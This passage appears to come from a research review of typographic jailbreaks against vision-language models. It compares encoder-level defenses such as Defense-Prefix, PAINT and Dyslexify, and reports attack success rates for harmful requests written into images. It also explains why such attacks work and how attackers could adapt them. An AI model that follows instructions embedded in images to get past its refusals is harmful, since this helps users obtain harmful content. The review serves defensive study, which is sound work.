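Other defenses evaluated on these tests often involve training more than the encoder. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) adversarially trains the whole VLM and evaluates it on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench as well as ImgJP. *E²AT* (2025) trains a VLM on attacked images and attacked prompts together. Such methods can at least change how often the language model refuses, which a plug-in encoder, by design, cannot do.

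### How newer models respond to written instructions

VLMs from 2025 and 2026 handle text in images better than LLaVA-1.5 does, but many still comply with some written requests. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* concludes from the FigStep results that even models with safety training remain susceptible when harmful content is presented as an image. *E²AT* reports success rates of 15% to 42% for multimodal attacks from JailBreakV-28K, a large collection of jailbreaks, on three undefended open VLMs.

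Li and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results, since at least one of their VLMs refused every written request. This suggests that developers can largely solve the problem for plainly written requests by training the language model, without changing how the encoder represents text. But the requests were easy to refuse, and Li and colleagues did not try to disguise the writing.

Closed models are also harder to mislead with false labels. In Westerhoff and colleagues' test, a handwritten word lowered accuracy by 3 points for GPT-4o and 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 39 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6. All three were nearly perfect with the writing covered.

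However, a model that resists false labels may still follow written requests. It passes the label test by recognising that the word is not the object, which requires reading well and judging correctly what the user asked. In a jailbreak, the user deliberately refers to the text, so a model with the same skills will recognise that the user wants the instruction followed, and only its training to refuse can stop it. Better reading can therefore raise the jailbreak's success rate. If a model refuses 60% of the requests it reads, improving r from 70% to 100% raises S from 28% to 40%.

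## Encoders altered to ignore written words

A robust encoder lets written requests through because it can still read them. A developer could instead alter the encoder to read badly or not at all. Researchers have built such encoders to solve an older problem, in which a false written label makes CLIP misclassify an object. Their methods seem unlikely to also stop a language model from carrying out a written request.

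### A false label and a written request

In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) show a photograph of a dog with a tag that reads "mouse". CLIP classifies the dog as a mouse because the image vector reflects the written word as well as the animal. When they added false labels to ten standard datasets, the average accuracy of a small CLIP model fell from 61.6% to 34.6%. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) found that false labels also mislead VLMs such as LLaVA-1.5, although more powerful models are less susceptible.

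A false label written on an object fools a classifier only if the image vector matches that label more closely than the true one. Suppose a photo shows a dog with the word "mouse" written on it, and its vector has a similarity of 0.30 to "mouse" and 0.25 to "dog". A defense that lowers the first number to 0.24 corrects the answer, even though the vector may still contain nearly everything about the word. If the image instead contains a written request and the user tells the model to follow it, the attack can work as long as the language model can make out the words. To stop it, the encoder would have to make the text unreadable, which is much harder than making it less prominent than the dog.

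### Training CLIP to prefer the object

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau developed one of the first defenses, a learned projection. It multiplies CLIP's output vectors by a matrix that is meant to separate what a picture shows from how words are spelled. PAINT instead fine-tunes the image encoder on pictures with false labels, then mixes the new weights with the old ones:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

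θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones. A small α keeps the encoder close to the original CLIP, and a larger α gives the fine-tuning more influence.

Azuma and Matsui's method, Defense-Prefix, inserts a learned artificial word before the class name in CLIP's text prompt, so that "a photo of a dog" has an extra word before "dog". Training adjusts only the vector for this word and leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. One loss rewards correct classification of pictures with false labels written on them, and another penalises any change in how CLIP classifies clean pictures.

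Azuma and Matsui compared the three methods on a ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model, with α = 0.35 for PAINT. The table gives average accuracy in percent on ten ordinary datasets, on the same ten with false labels added to the images by software, and on three sets of real-world attack images.

| Method | Ordinary images | Added labels | Real-world labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
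| Projection | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

The projection lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 12 points, while the other two methods lower it by two points or less. PAINT does best on added labels, which resemble its training images, but Defense-Prefix does better on real-world labels. Even PAINT recovers only slightly more than half of the accuracy lost to added labels.

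Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization*, apply preference optimisation, the technique behind AdPO, to CLIP itself. The object's name o is the preferred answer and the written word w the rejected one. CLIP's probability for each label depends on the dot product of the image and text vectors, so the usual preference loss simplifies to

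L = −log σ(βh), where h = (φ(x) − φ₀(x)) · (ψ(o) − ψ(w)) / τ

As before, φ is the image encoder in training, φ₀ is its frozen copy and ψ is the text encoder. The loss falls as the image vector moves away from the written word and towards the object. A second term keeps CLIP's outputs on clean images close to the original ones.

The method may not help against written requests, because its loss only measures movement along the line between two labels. An encoder could achieve a low loss and still keep the rest of a written sentence in other parts of the vector.

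### Switching off the parts that read

Other methods target the parts of CLIP that respond to text. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of CLIP's internal vectors as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They identified features that are more active when a picture contains a false written label, added others that point in similar directions, and set all of these to zero, 495 of 49,152 in total. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 such pictures, and fell by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Combining the method with Defense-Prefix worked at least as well as either alone on all three test sets, and clearly better on one.

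Dyslexify works on attention heads, the components through which one token collects information from others. Hufe and colleagues added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. A head's score is

T = Σ over images of (attention to patches with text / attention to all patches)

where attention means that of the class token. The method then works through the heads from the highest score down:

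1. It switches off a head's contribution to the class token.
2. It leaves the head off only if this improves accuracy on pictures with false labels.
3. It stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures has dropped by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have failed to help.

This switches off 29 of 288 attention heads in a ViT-L, which is the same size as LLaVA's encoder but was trained on different data. Hufe and colleagues compared the result with Defense-Prefix on three sets of pictures containing false written labels and three ordinary datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

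| Test | No defense | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels: RTA-100 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 71.0 |
| False labels: Disentangling | 50.6 | 82.8 | 60.6 |
| False labels: PAINT's test set | 61.8 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| Ordinary: ImageNet-100 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Ordinary: Food-101 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Ordinary: Aircraft | 36.4 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

Dyslexify gains 10 to 17 points on pictures with false labels and loses less than two on ordinary pictures. Neither Dyslexify nor Defense-Prefix is better on every dataset. Defense-Prefix's lead on Disentangling is too large to be chance, even with only 180 images, but Dyslexify's lead on PAINT's 110 images could be chance. Defense-Prefix probably improves on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures because it was trained on that dataset.

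Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They argue that one isn't feasible because an attacker cannot use gradients to choose words. This argument is not convincing, because an attacker can try many fonts, sizes and positions without a gradient, and can also optimise the pixels around the text. They themselves warn that someone could craft images to make the text-reading heads more active.

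### What happens inside a VLM

Most of these changes would not reach LLaVA's language model, which receives only patch vectors from the image encoder's second-to-last layer. Defense-Prefix changes the input to CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA does not use. The projection and Joseph and colleagues' edit both act at the end of the image encoder, after LLaVA takes its vectors. Dyslexify changes only the class token, so it can affect the patch vectors only indirectly, and Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit its use in VLMs. PAINT retrains the image encoder's weights, so its effect could carry over to LLaVA, but that seems untested.

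Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, adapted the idea to newer VLMs. They used random probes to find text-reading heads, which takes less than a minute per encoder. Switching these heads off in CLIP raised average classification accuracy on pictures with false written labels from 57.7% to 77.0% across five model sizes. For Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, they removed the heads' output from all the patch vectors. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.7 points, depending on the model.

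Even these small gains may have little to do with reading. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the same group also switched off randomly chosen heads in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On the easy questions, accuracy was 50.7% with all heads on, 51.7% with the text-reading heads off and 51.8% with the random ones off. The choice of heads mattered mainly on the hard questions, where accuracy was 0.9 points higher with the text-reading heads off than with the random ones off. Qwen3-VL gained about two points, which is more than chance would explain, but Liu and colleagues did not report a comparison with random heads for it. InternVL3.5 did not improve.

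The difference between CLIP and the VLMs probably comes from how much of the encoder's output each one uses. CLIP classifies an image from a single vector, and a few attention heads carry most of the information about written words into it. A VLM also receives the vectors of the patches where the letters are, which can contain information about the letters even if no head copies it elsewhere.

All of these VLM tests use misleading labels. None of the methods seems to have been tested on written requests, harmful or otherwise.

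There is also little evidence about how well these encoders still read. Hufe and colleagues had CLIP pick the word shown in a picture from a short list. Dyslexify lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 35.5% for the ViT-L and from 63.5% to 51.3% for the larger ViT-H. The ViT-H kept four fifths of its reading accuracy, even though its accuracy on pictures with false labels rose by 21 points. An encoder can therefore resist false labels and still read well enough to pass on a request.

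Liu and colleagues found almost no change in VLM accuracy on pictures without misleading text, but the questions they used do not test reading. They leave the loss in reading ability to future work. Nobody seems to have measured how any of these methods affects a VLM's ability to read documents or street signs.

### The encoder cannot tell which text is harmful

A future method that made a VLM's encoder unable to read would block useful text along with harmful requests. If the encoder treats all text alike and the language model refuses as often as before, the success rate of harmful written requests falls only in proportion to the model's ability to read. Cutting that rate by 90% would therefore mean losing 90% of that ability.

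Removing only part of a VLM's ability to read would not be enough. If it lost the same share of that ability as the ViT-L did with Dyslexify (46%), an attack with a 60% success rate would still succeed 32% of the time. In practice the tradeoff could be even worse. An attacker can write in large, clear letters, while the text on a receipt or a medicine label is often small, so the model might become unable to read the receipt long before it stopped reading the attack.

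The heads that Liu and colleagues identified seem to respond to the look of writing regardless of what it says. When they replaced real words with scrambled characters, their method ranked the heads of the smallest CLIP model they tested in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. For a much larger model, the correlation was 0.79. Liu and colleagues also built a version that switches off a head only when it is unusually active. With one way of choosing heads, this reduces the average loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but it would presumably also stop the encoder from reading text in ordinary photographs, such as a picture of a menu.

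A more sophisticated encoder would still lack the information it needs to tell legitimate requests from harmful ones. In LLaVA, only the language model receives the user's prompt. The encoder receives just the image, so it produces the same vectors whatever the user asks. A moderator may need a VLM to read a threatening poster so they can report it, while another user may want the model to continue the threat.

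*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the encoder an instruction along with the image, so that it can represent either the object or the text. This could help an honest user who has been sent a picture with a false label, but it would not stop a jailbreaking user, who would instruct the encoder to read the text.

Many applications need to recognise objects and read text at once. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) give the example of recognising pedestrians while reading traffic signs. Their benchmark, RIO-Bench, tests whether a VLM can decide from the context when to use text, and they found that strong VLMs and existing defenses fail to balance object recognition with reading. Liu and colleagues took their VLM questions from this benchmark, but only those that call for ignoring the text. In *Reading Between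 the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) study written instructions aimed at VLM agents, including agents that operate browsers, which could hardly work without reading. They found that vulnerability varies so much between models that no single defense suits them all.

Developers can remove text before the image reaches the encoder. Hufe and colleagues tried a text detector that blurs any writing it finds. On ImageNet-100 pictures with false labels, this raised the ViT-L's accuracy from 51.9% to 75.1%, compared with 72.2% for Dyslexify, and it beat Dyslexify at every other model size too. The detector has to run on every image, but it removes the words regardless of which vectors the VLM uses. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) puts unrelated words in place of text that is likely to affect the answer, then checks whether the answer stays the same across two edited copies. This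 works on closed models and reaches a recovery rate of 68 to 75% with a harm rate of about 1% or less.

Both methods make it harder for the model to answer questions about the text itself. A developer could instead extract the words with text recognition and check them together with the prompt, as if the user had typed them. This would preserve useful text, but the filtering would happen outside the encoder.

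### Where not reading is acceptable

An encoder that ignores text suits tasks where the answer should depend only on an object's appearance. Hufe and colleagues tested Dyslexify on a CLIP model for skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, false written labels lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4% without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. Such an encoder would also suit sorting fruit or identifying animals in wildlife camera photographs. These systems usually choose from a fixed list of classes and follow no instructions, so they face false labels but not jailbreaks.

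Even in medical images, some text is useful. X-rays often carry an "R" to mark the patient's right side, and Hufe and colleagues suggest that such markers may explain why an X-ray model encodes writing more strongly than the skin model does. Before using an encoder that ignores text, a hospital would have to check that interpreting its images doesn't depend on such markers.
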